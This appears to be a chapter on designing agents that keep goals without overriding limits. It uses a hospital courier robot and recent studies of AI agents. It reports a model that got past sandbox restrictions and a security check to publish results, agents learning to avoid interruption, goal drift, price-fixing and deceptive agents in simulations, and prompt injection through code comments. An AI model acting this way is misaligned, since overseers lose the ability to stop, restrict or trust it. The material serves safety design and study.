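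A designer can instead set a minimum time between switches, which control engineers call a dwell time. This also prevents rapid switching, but it delays the response to an emergency unless the designer makes an exception. Peet points out in lecture notes on switched systems that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. Testing each behaviour separately is therefore not enough to predict what an agent will do when it switches between them.

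### Model checking an agent's program

The group that used a model checker to find the Remote Agent deadlock first had to build a simplified model of the code. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues developed Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a checker for belief-desire-intention agents that works on the agent's own program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that AJPF checks this program before the agent runs it, so the checking doesn't slow the agent down. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes the wider framework, which works with many belief-desire-intention languages as long as they have an interpreter written in Java.

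These agents suit model checking because their beliefs and intentions are explicit in the program. One property that AJPF can check is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. For the courier, this is

◇BEL(courier, at laboratory).

The checker runs the program and explores each alternative wherever the agent could receive different information or make a different choice. The property holds if, in every run, the courier comes to believe it is at the laboratory. Otherwise, the checker can show the designer a run in which the courier never comes to believe this.

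The proof concerns the agent's belief, so a courier with a faulty location sensor could satisfy the property while standing in the wrong corridor. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a courier that arrived at midnight would also satisfy it. The result also depends on the designer's assumptions about the hospital. The property fails if the checker allows every corridor to stay shut forever, so the designer has to assume that some route will open, and the proof doesn't apply to a day when none does.

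The number of cases can also become too large to check. If six yes-or-no facts can change before each of five decisions, there are 64⁵, or about a billion, possible sequences of information. Checkers skip states they have already explored, but each extra fact still multiplies the possibilities.

Properties of the agent's own reasoning need fewer assumptions about the world. For example, a designer could check that whenever the courier believes the doctor has cancelled a test, it later drops its intention to deliver the sample:

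□(BEL(courier, cancelled) → ◇¬INTEND(courier, deliver)).

Here □ means "always". This would show that the courier responds correctly to news of a cancellation, but not that the news will reach it.

### A simple controller as a backup

Model checking of this kind does not work for an agent whose decisions come from a large neural network, because the network has no explicit plans or beliefs to check. Runtime assurance avoids the need to verify the complex controller by having a simple, verified one take over when the complex one is about to make the system unsafe. Crenshaw (2008) traces a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, to Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

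Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combined system always sorts correctly, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

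It is often impossible to check whether a robot's command is the right one, but a monitor can check whether the command would keep the robot in a safe state. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in this form:

- If the predicted next state is safe, carry out the complex controller's command.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

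The definition of "safe" has to include what will happen next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A backup controller must therefore take over while it can still prevent the accident.

A robot that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* travels v²/(2a) before it stops. If the courier travels at 1 metre a second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop. If the monitor checks only once a second, the robot may travel another metre before the next check, so the backup has to take over when an obstacle is 2 metres away. At 2 metres a second, the courier needs 4 metres to stop and may travel 2 metres between checks, so the distance rises to 6 metres.

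Taking over too early is also a problem, because the courier would brake for people it could easily have steered around. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that must balance these risks. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "complex controller" here was the pilot, which shows that the method does not depend on how the main controller works.

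The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the system. A ground robot can often stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its backup might circle in airspace known to be clear. Even for the courier, stopping is unsafe if the robot blocks a fire exit or a team rushing to a patient. A software agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete. Stopping is therefore a safe backup only if the designer has checked that the system can safely remain in the state where it stops.

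Once the danger has passed, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which keep the backup in charge until a release condition is met, from *unlatched* ones, which return control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. An unlatched system could switch back and forth between controllers if the main controller keeps heading for the same danger. In *Global Asymptotic Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, Wintz, Sanfelice and Hespanha use two adjustable thresholds to switch between a certified and an uncertified controller, and prove that the combination is stable.

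*Shielding* applies a similar idea to learned policies. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), designers write safety rules in temporal logic, and a program builds a shield that enforces them. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a shield can replace an unsafe action with a safe one, such as turning right. The rules can cover several steps, such as forbidding the agent to take a certain action three times in a row.

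A shield needs at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. This is practical for collisions but much harder for emails that will offend someone, because nobody has a reliable formula for predicting offence. Runtime assurance can also fail if its predictions differ too much from reality, as when the courier's stopping distance is calculated for a dry floor and the floor is wet.

### How consistently language-model agents behave

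A backup controller can limit the harm an agent does without predicting its actions. Predicting a language-model agent's actions mostly requires observing its past behaviour, which is useful only if the agent behaves much the same way each time.

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models. Yagubyan scored the similarity of each pair of runs by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Two three-call sequences that differ in one call score 0.67.

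The average score was 0.87 for the sequence of tools, but only 0.69 on a similar measure for the details the agent gave those tools, such as dates and search terms. The final reply had the same wording in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons. When the request was ambiguous, the average scores for tool sequence and details fell to 0.79 and 0.52. Agents that used the same tools each time also succeeded more often.

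Yagubyan found that 60 per cent of differences between runs began in the first two steps, and suggested that monitoring those steps would catch most of the variation. This is weak evidence for longer tasks, because even the hard tasks in the test took only about three tool calls on average. The models tested were also older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Consistency does not ensure that an agent is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports on 8,000 runs with four models, which averaged between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per question. On hard questions, the agents were wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where they behaved consistently. Hard questions were defined as ones the models usually got wrong, so a high error rate was likely.

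Success rates also do not show how predictable an agent's outcomes are. If one agent always solves the same three of five tasks and another solves every task three times out of five, both succeed 60 per cent of the time, but only the first agent's outcomes are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this predictability by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.04.

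One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on two sets of tasks. All of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had low consistency of outcome. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Their use of computation also varied widely, which makes response times hard to predict. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they could find more ways to do a task.

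Another way to predict the outcome is to ask the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence was closer to their success rates than earlier models' was. But a model that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them gives no indication of which tasks will fail. On GAIA, a test of general research tasks, recent models were not noticeably better than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

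All of these tests repeated the same task, but people usually want to know how an agent will behave on a new one. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared six systems on software tasks and found that consistency within a task can differ from consistency across tasks, so an agent that repeats itself on one task may approach the next quite differently.

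### Whether a stated plan predicts the actions that follow

A written plan seems to offer a better forecast, since the agent states what it will do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on three open models follow their plans. Each model wrote a plan, which went into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop. A program then checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the stated order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed for one model, Qwen3.6-35B.

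| Type of task | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 24 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 36 | 32 | 18 | 9 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 24 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42 | 59 | 40 | 18 |

Across the three models, between 12 and 45 per cent of runs followed the plan on the first three sets of tasks, and between 42 and 68 per cent on WebArena. Long plans were much less reliable as forecasts, partly because they contain more steps to miss. If an agent had an 80 per cent chance of following each step, it would follow a five-step plan in full 33 per cent of the time and a nine-step plan 13 per cent. The results on Mind2Web are close to this pattern, but the drop in the household tasks is much steeper.

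The exact percentages are uncertain. Two people checked 100 of the household runs, and their agreement with the program was only about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with each other no better, so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a step. An agent can also be right to depart from its plan when it learns something new, and the test did not separate good reasons for departing from bad ones.

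A designer can make a plan a better forecast by having a separate program enforce it. Enforcing a fixed plan makes the order of the steps certain, but the agents completed the whole plan in only 54 to 73 per cent of household tasks. Enforcement raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48 to 56 per cent, but Qwen's only from 54 to 55. Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek's rate rose to 92 per cent with a method that carries out several plans and keeps the best result, though much of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

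Even when an agent's actions match a plan, the plan may not be the cause. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a program that repairs software. The prompt gave the plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it, and test the repair. When they removed the plan, two of the four models still did most of these steps in much the same order, probably because they had learned to do so in training. When the prompt told the models to fix the fault before reproducing it, one of them, Devstral-small, still often reproduced it first, so predictions based on the plan would often have been wrong.

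Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models repair more faults and helped DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. The forecasts here were also much easier to check than those in Oota and colleagues' study. Two people and an automatic program agreed almost perfectly on which phase an action belonged to, because a phase such as "fix the fault" is much broader than a single step. A supervisor may therefore be able to tell fairly reliably which phase an agent has reached, even if its next action is hard to predict.

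## Safety failures from too much persistence and from too much responsiveness

An agent that is too persistent may work around limits people have set, while one that is too responsive may abandon its goal because of something it reads. In a courier robot, these faults mostly waste time. They are more serious when an agent can publish data, spend money or change other people's files, because stopping the agent afterwards doesn't undo its actions.

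### When a limit looks like an obstacle

Suppose the shortest way to the laboratory runs through an isolation ward, and staff lock the ward's door to keep the hospital courier robot out. The robot's planner treats the locked door like the shut fire door, as a blocked route, so the robot looks for another way through, such as a side entrance or a porter who will open the door. This is the right response at the fire door but wrong at the isolation ward. A robot with a persistent goal, in Cohen and Levesque's sense, would keep trying in both cases, because a refusal makes the delivery neither complete nor impossible.

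An agent that keeps trying also has more chances to find a gap, so a lock that is good enough for an agent that soon gives up may not stop a more persistent one. If each attempt to enter the ward had a 2 per cent chance of success, a robot that gave up after three attempts would get in about 6 per cent of the time, while one that made a hundred attempts would get in 87 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to Slack, but the test's documentation asked participants to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the documentation and spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on its computing environment that should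 have kept it from reaching GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met these restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own record attempts.

In another task, a security check blocked the model while it was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. The model found a way round the check and openly wrote that it was doing so.

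OpenAI paused internal access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, so it trained this one to do better. It also added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI published no rates, so its account shows that such failures happen but not how common they were or how much the safeguards reduced them.

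### Learning to avoid the stop button

People can often stop an agent that is doing harm, but an agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

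Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many learning agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward they will get if they take action a in state s and then carry on. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards a target, which it computes from the reward r, the next state s′ and the discount factor γ. Two common rules use different targets:

- **Sarsa** uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.
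- **Q-learning** uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions the agent could take next.

When a person interrupts the agent, they force its next action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, while Q-learning does not.

Suppose the courier earns 10 for a delivery through the main corridor and 8 for one by the detour. Half the time, nurses stop it in the main corridor, which ends the trip with no reward. Without discounting, the main corridor's value under Sarsa is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to take the detour, where nobody stops it. Under Q-learning the value is 10, because driving on is the best action available there, so the robot keeps using the main corridor and being stopped by nurses.

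Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Even after many interruptions, the agent ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa lacks this property, but a small change provides it. When someone interrupts the agent, the modified rule replaces the forced action in its target with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs depend on several assumptions:

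- The environment is a finite, fully observed Markov decision process in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state. A stop button that always worked could prevent this, so at first the agent ignores some interruptions at random, and the chance that it obeys rises gradually towards certainty.
- The designer has given the agent a correct reward function.

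The second assumption is a problem in practice because a new robot may be the one that most needs a reliable button. The guarantee also holds only in the limit of unlimited experience. Orseau and Armstrong extended a weaker form of it to an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, though no computer could run their agent. They left open whether designers can easily adapt all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly. This matters because developers mostly train language-model agents with such methods.

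An agent that learns to ignore interruptions also doesn't prepare for them. If staff switch off the robots at 2:00 every night, the courier might set out with a sample at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution. The courier also doesn't learn why the nurses stop it. If they stop it because emergency teams use the corridor, someone has to tell the robot that in another way.

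### When the user withdraws the request

A courier robot that is stopped may still have its delivery goal when it restarts. If the goal is relativised to the doctor's request for a test, it ends when the doctor cancels the test, so the robot has no reason to treat the cancellation as an obstacle.

The weakness is that the goal depends on the courier's estimate of what the doctor wants. Suppose an unnecessary delivery wastes 10 minutes, while abandoning a necessary one wastes 60 because a nurse has to take a new sample. To minimise wasted time, the courier will ignore a cancellation if it estimates more than a 10/70, or 14 per cent, chance that the doctor cancelled by mistake. If doctors make this mistake 5 per cent of the time but the courier's estimate is 20 per cent, it will override every cancellation, even though its goal is to do what the doctor wants. A designer can prevent this by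 making any cancellation from the doctor's own account end the goal, whatever the courier's estimate, but the hospital will then lose a few samples to mistaken cancellations.

A relativised goal also does not limit the methods an agent uses while the request stands. In OpenAI's test, nobody had withdrawn the task, so the condition would not have stopped the model. A limit on methods has to work more like Bratman and colleagues' compatibility filter. Once the isolation ward is locked, the robot's planner should exclude every route through it until someone with authority restores them, rather than count the lock as a failed attempt and try again.

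### Goal drift

An agent that is too responsive may lose its goal even if no one withdraws it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, called the system prompt, gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. Each share served one goal or the other. Over 30 rounds of trading, the agent received emails and news articles arguing for the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch.

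The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal fell below the share in a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly in every case when the agent was told to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other.

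Another test required the agent to change what it was doing. It pursued profit as a temporary step, and once the fund met a set target it had to return to minimising emissions. Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of drift:

- **Drift through action:** the agent went on buying high-emission shares, or held back money it should have invested.
- **Drift through inaction:** the agent did not sell the high-emission shares it already owned.

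The agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost stopped making the wrong purchases, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old shares it kept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction, after a temporary phase of 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds.

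If staff told the courier to stop serving Ward 4, it could drift in these two ways by accepting new jobs from the ward or by keeping the old ones on its list. A monitor that checks each action against the goal could catch the first fault when the courier accepts a job, but it would miss the second because keeping an old job involves no new action. To catch the second, the monitor would have to compare the whole job list with the current instructions periodically.

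The record's length alone did not seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores were much lower. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of behaviour in the record, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

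Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best one. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that newer models hardly drifted under the original pressure. They then made the test harder by having each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds. In a separate test, the model worked towards profit for 15 rounds before they edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal.

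| Model | Working alone under pressure | Taking over from a drifted agent | After the goal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Returns to the assigned goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No drift | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | No drift | Identifies the goal but struggles to pursue it | Usually adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

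Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking also kept the old goal. Menon and colleagues edited the prompt without sending a message about it, so the model may have missed the change rather than refused to follow it.

Drift through inaction appeared again when models took over from GPT-4o mini after a long temporary phase. Most of them invested new money correctly but did not sell the old shares. Unclear instructions may explain some of this, since GPT-5-mini often fell short until the prompt stated that the whole budget included shares the fund already owned. Most models also recovered much better in a simpler simulation that involved ranking hospital patients. The results suggest a risk for systems in which one agent continues another's work, but they don't show how often an agent would inherit drift in ordinary use.

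### Running a business for a simulated year

Unlike the trading test, which deliberately pushed agents away from their goals, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could stay on course while running a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, so poor results would mainly reflect an inability to keep going. Performance often got worse over long runs, and even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens.

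Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the later version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and deals with problems such as adversarial suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August on a competition in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines and could email one another under false names. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this depended partly on what the other two models did, so it can't be compared with scores from agents working alone.

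In these failures, unlike the earlier ones, the agents kept pursuing profit for a whole year, but did so by fixing prices and breaking agreements. Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, reported in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that several recent Claude models had behaved deceptively. Claude Opus 4.8 had been an improvement, but the newer Claude Fable 5 was a step back towards the earlier models. Staying on course for longer had not made the models reliably better behaved.

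### Instructions from the environment

A language-model agent reads emails, web pages, files and tool output as it works. *Prompt injection* occurs when the agent follows text from one of these sources as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the text it finds in one long sequence, and the form of a sentence doesn't reliably show whether the user wrote it.

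The writer of the text need not be hostile. In OpenAI's GitHub incident, the documentation was an ordinary set of rules for people entering the test. The model should have treated the rules as information about the test, but it followed them as an order about where to publish.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often comments in code led agents to break a rule in their system prompt. In each run, an agent handled 12 programming requests, and each experiment had ten runs. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier security check, but the comments argued for repeating the check before each sensitive operation. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 mostly kept to it.

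When Saebo and colleagues reversed the experiment, so that the rule required the extra checks and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini rarely broke the rule. Comments therefore moved it towards security much more easily than away from it. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception in another experiment, where comments led it to export personal data without anonymising it.

The 100 per cent figure comes from one model and one pair of values, so it is not a general success rate for attackers. Many programmers would also think GPT-5 mini was right to repeat the check. But the model had no way to verify the comments, so anyone able to edit the code could have invented a security problem to stop the agent from following a legitimate instruction.

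One defence is to train models to rank their sources, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from elsewhere. Menon and colleagues tested whether models put the system prompt first by having a user contradict it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the GPT models, yet it was among the most likely to inherit another agent's drift. A model can therefore rank two explicit instructions correctly and still copy behaviour from the history it is given.

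### Why one level of commitment cannot prevent both failures

A designer cannot always prevent both kinds of failure by adjusting the agent's level of commitment. Suppose the courier reconsiders its goal whenever a message's urgency, scored from 0 to 10, reaches a set threshold. A doctor's routine cancellation scores 2, and a forged notice that a patient will die unless the sample goes to Room 12 scores 9. The robot should act on the cancellation and ignore the notice, but any threshold low enough to let the cancellation through also lets the notice through.

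OpenAI's model was both too responsive and too persistent within a single task. It followed the documentation instead of its instructions, then continued when the restrictions should have stopped it. A less persistent model might have given up on GitHub, as the earlier ones did, but it would have been no better at recognising whose instructions to follow. Qwen3-235B likewise abandoned its assigned goal after reading another agent's record, but kept an old goal after its system prompt changed. Both results fit a model that continues whatever pattern it finds in the record, and changing how committed that model is to its goals would not remove this tendency.

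### Sorting events by what they may change

A designer can instead decide in advance which kinds of events can change the goal, which can change only the plan, and which can stop the agent without changing either. The courier's rules might be as follows.

| Event | Goal | Plan | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fire door shuts | No change | Find another route | Continues |
| Staff close the isolation ward to robots | No change | Remove every route through the ward | Continues |
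| The robot reads a notice or an email | No change | May change after a check | Continues |
| A ward's terminal sends a request | Adds a delivery | Fit it in | Continues |
| The doctor cancels the test | Ends that delivery | Drop its remaining steps | Continues |
| Someone presses the button on the robot | No change | No change | Stops |
| The control room sends a stop message | No change | No change | Stops |

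The robot applies these rules according to who sent a message and by what route, regardless of how urgent the wording is. The doctor's quiet cancellation ends the delivery, and the alarming notice about Room 12 does not redirect it. The doctor can cancel only their own tests. Under the same rules, the documentation in OpenAI's test could have influenced how the model did its training run but not where it published the results.

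Such rules are hard to enforce inside a language model, which may treat them like any other text. A separate program can enforce them more reliably. It stores the list of goals and accepts changes only from authorised senders, while the model proposes plans and actions. The program can also refuse any action, such as publishing a file, that no approved goal covers.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested an agent with a similar division of work on simple interactive games. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had an external store of commitments, but departed from the plan at essentially every step without the store. This is weak evidence for the design, because the agent without the store was not shown the plan that Arjmandi used to score it and so could hardly have followed it. The main result also comes from only a few runs of one game, and no version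 of the agent completed a level in any game.

Storing the goal separately does not ensure that the agent's actions serve it. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift from the goal is hard to detect because it builds up from actions that each look plausible, and a check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. The paper proposes a second agent that watches for drift and corrects it during the task. That agent would need clear rules about what it may change, because false instructions could also reach the first agent through a supervisor that can rewrite its goal.

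### A forged stop message

Stop messages are hard for these rules to handle, because a robot should obey them without argument, but they can be forged. Suppose an attacker broadcasts "Control room: all robots stop" by radio while the courier is carrying a sample due at 10:30. If robots obey every such message, anyone with a radio can halt every robot in the hospital. Letting the courier's planner decide whether the message is genuine can make the robot too persistent again, because a planner that puts a high value on the delivery may too readily dismiss a real stop message as a forgery.

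The check should therefore be separate from the planner. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the designers specify which signals count as an interruption, such as a digitally signed message. The control room attaches a code to its stop message, and only someone with the secret key can produce that code. A small program on the robot verifies the code and stops the wheels, much as a monitor in runtime assurance hands control to a backup. The attacker's message has no valid code, so it doesn't stop the robot.

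The attacker could record a genuine stop command and broadcast it again the next day. To prevent this, the control room can number its messages, and the robot can accept each number only once. Jamming the radio is harder to deal with, because a genuine stop command would never arrive. The robot could pause whenever it has heard nothing from the control room for ten seconds, but the attacker could then halt it by jamming. The designer has to accept either this risk or the risk that the control room sometimes can't stop the robot. For a courier robot that can wait safely at the side of a corridor, an unwanted pause is usually less harmful than a missed stop command.

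An unsigned stop message might also come from a nurse who can see a danger but is using the wrong terminal. The robot could pause for two minutes while it asks the control room. Suppose one unsigned message in 20 is genuine, and ignoring a genuine one does as much harm as a 200-minute delay. Ignoring an unsigned message then does as much harm, on average, as a 10-minute delay, so the robot should pause. An attacker could send 15 messages in a row and hold up the sample for half an hour. The designer could limit the number of such pauses in an hour and keep the button on the robot working at all times. An attacker would have to reach the robot to press that button, and could stop only one robot at a time.

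Restarting the robot should require stronger proof than stopping it. A forged stop usually causes a delay, but a forged restart could set a robot moving while someone is trapped under it. Orders that change the goal also need strong proof, because a robot sent to a false delivery address could lose the sample. A signature shows only that someone used the right key, so it doesn't protect against mistakes by the control room or an attacker who has stolen the key.

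The attacker could also leave the goal alone and falsify a fact that the plan relies on. Suppose someone puts up a notice that reads "The laboratory has moved to Room 12". It contains no order, and a robot has to be able to respond when a room really moves. But if the courier accepts the notice, it will take the sample to Room 12 while still pursuing its original goal of delivering to the laboratory. The designer therefore has to protect some facts as carefully as the goal. The courier can act on a notice that a corridor is shut, because a false one would delay it by only a few minutes. It should check the laboratory's address with the control room.
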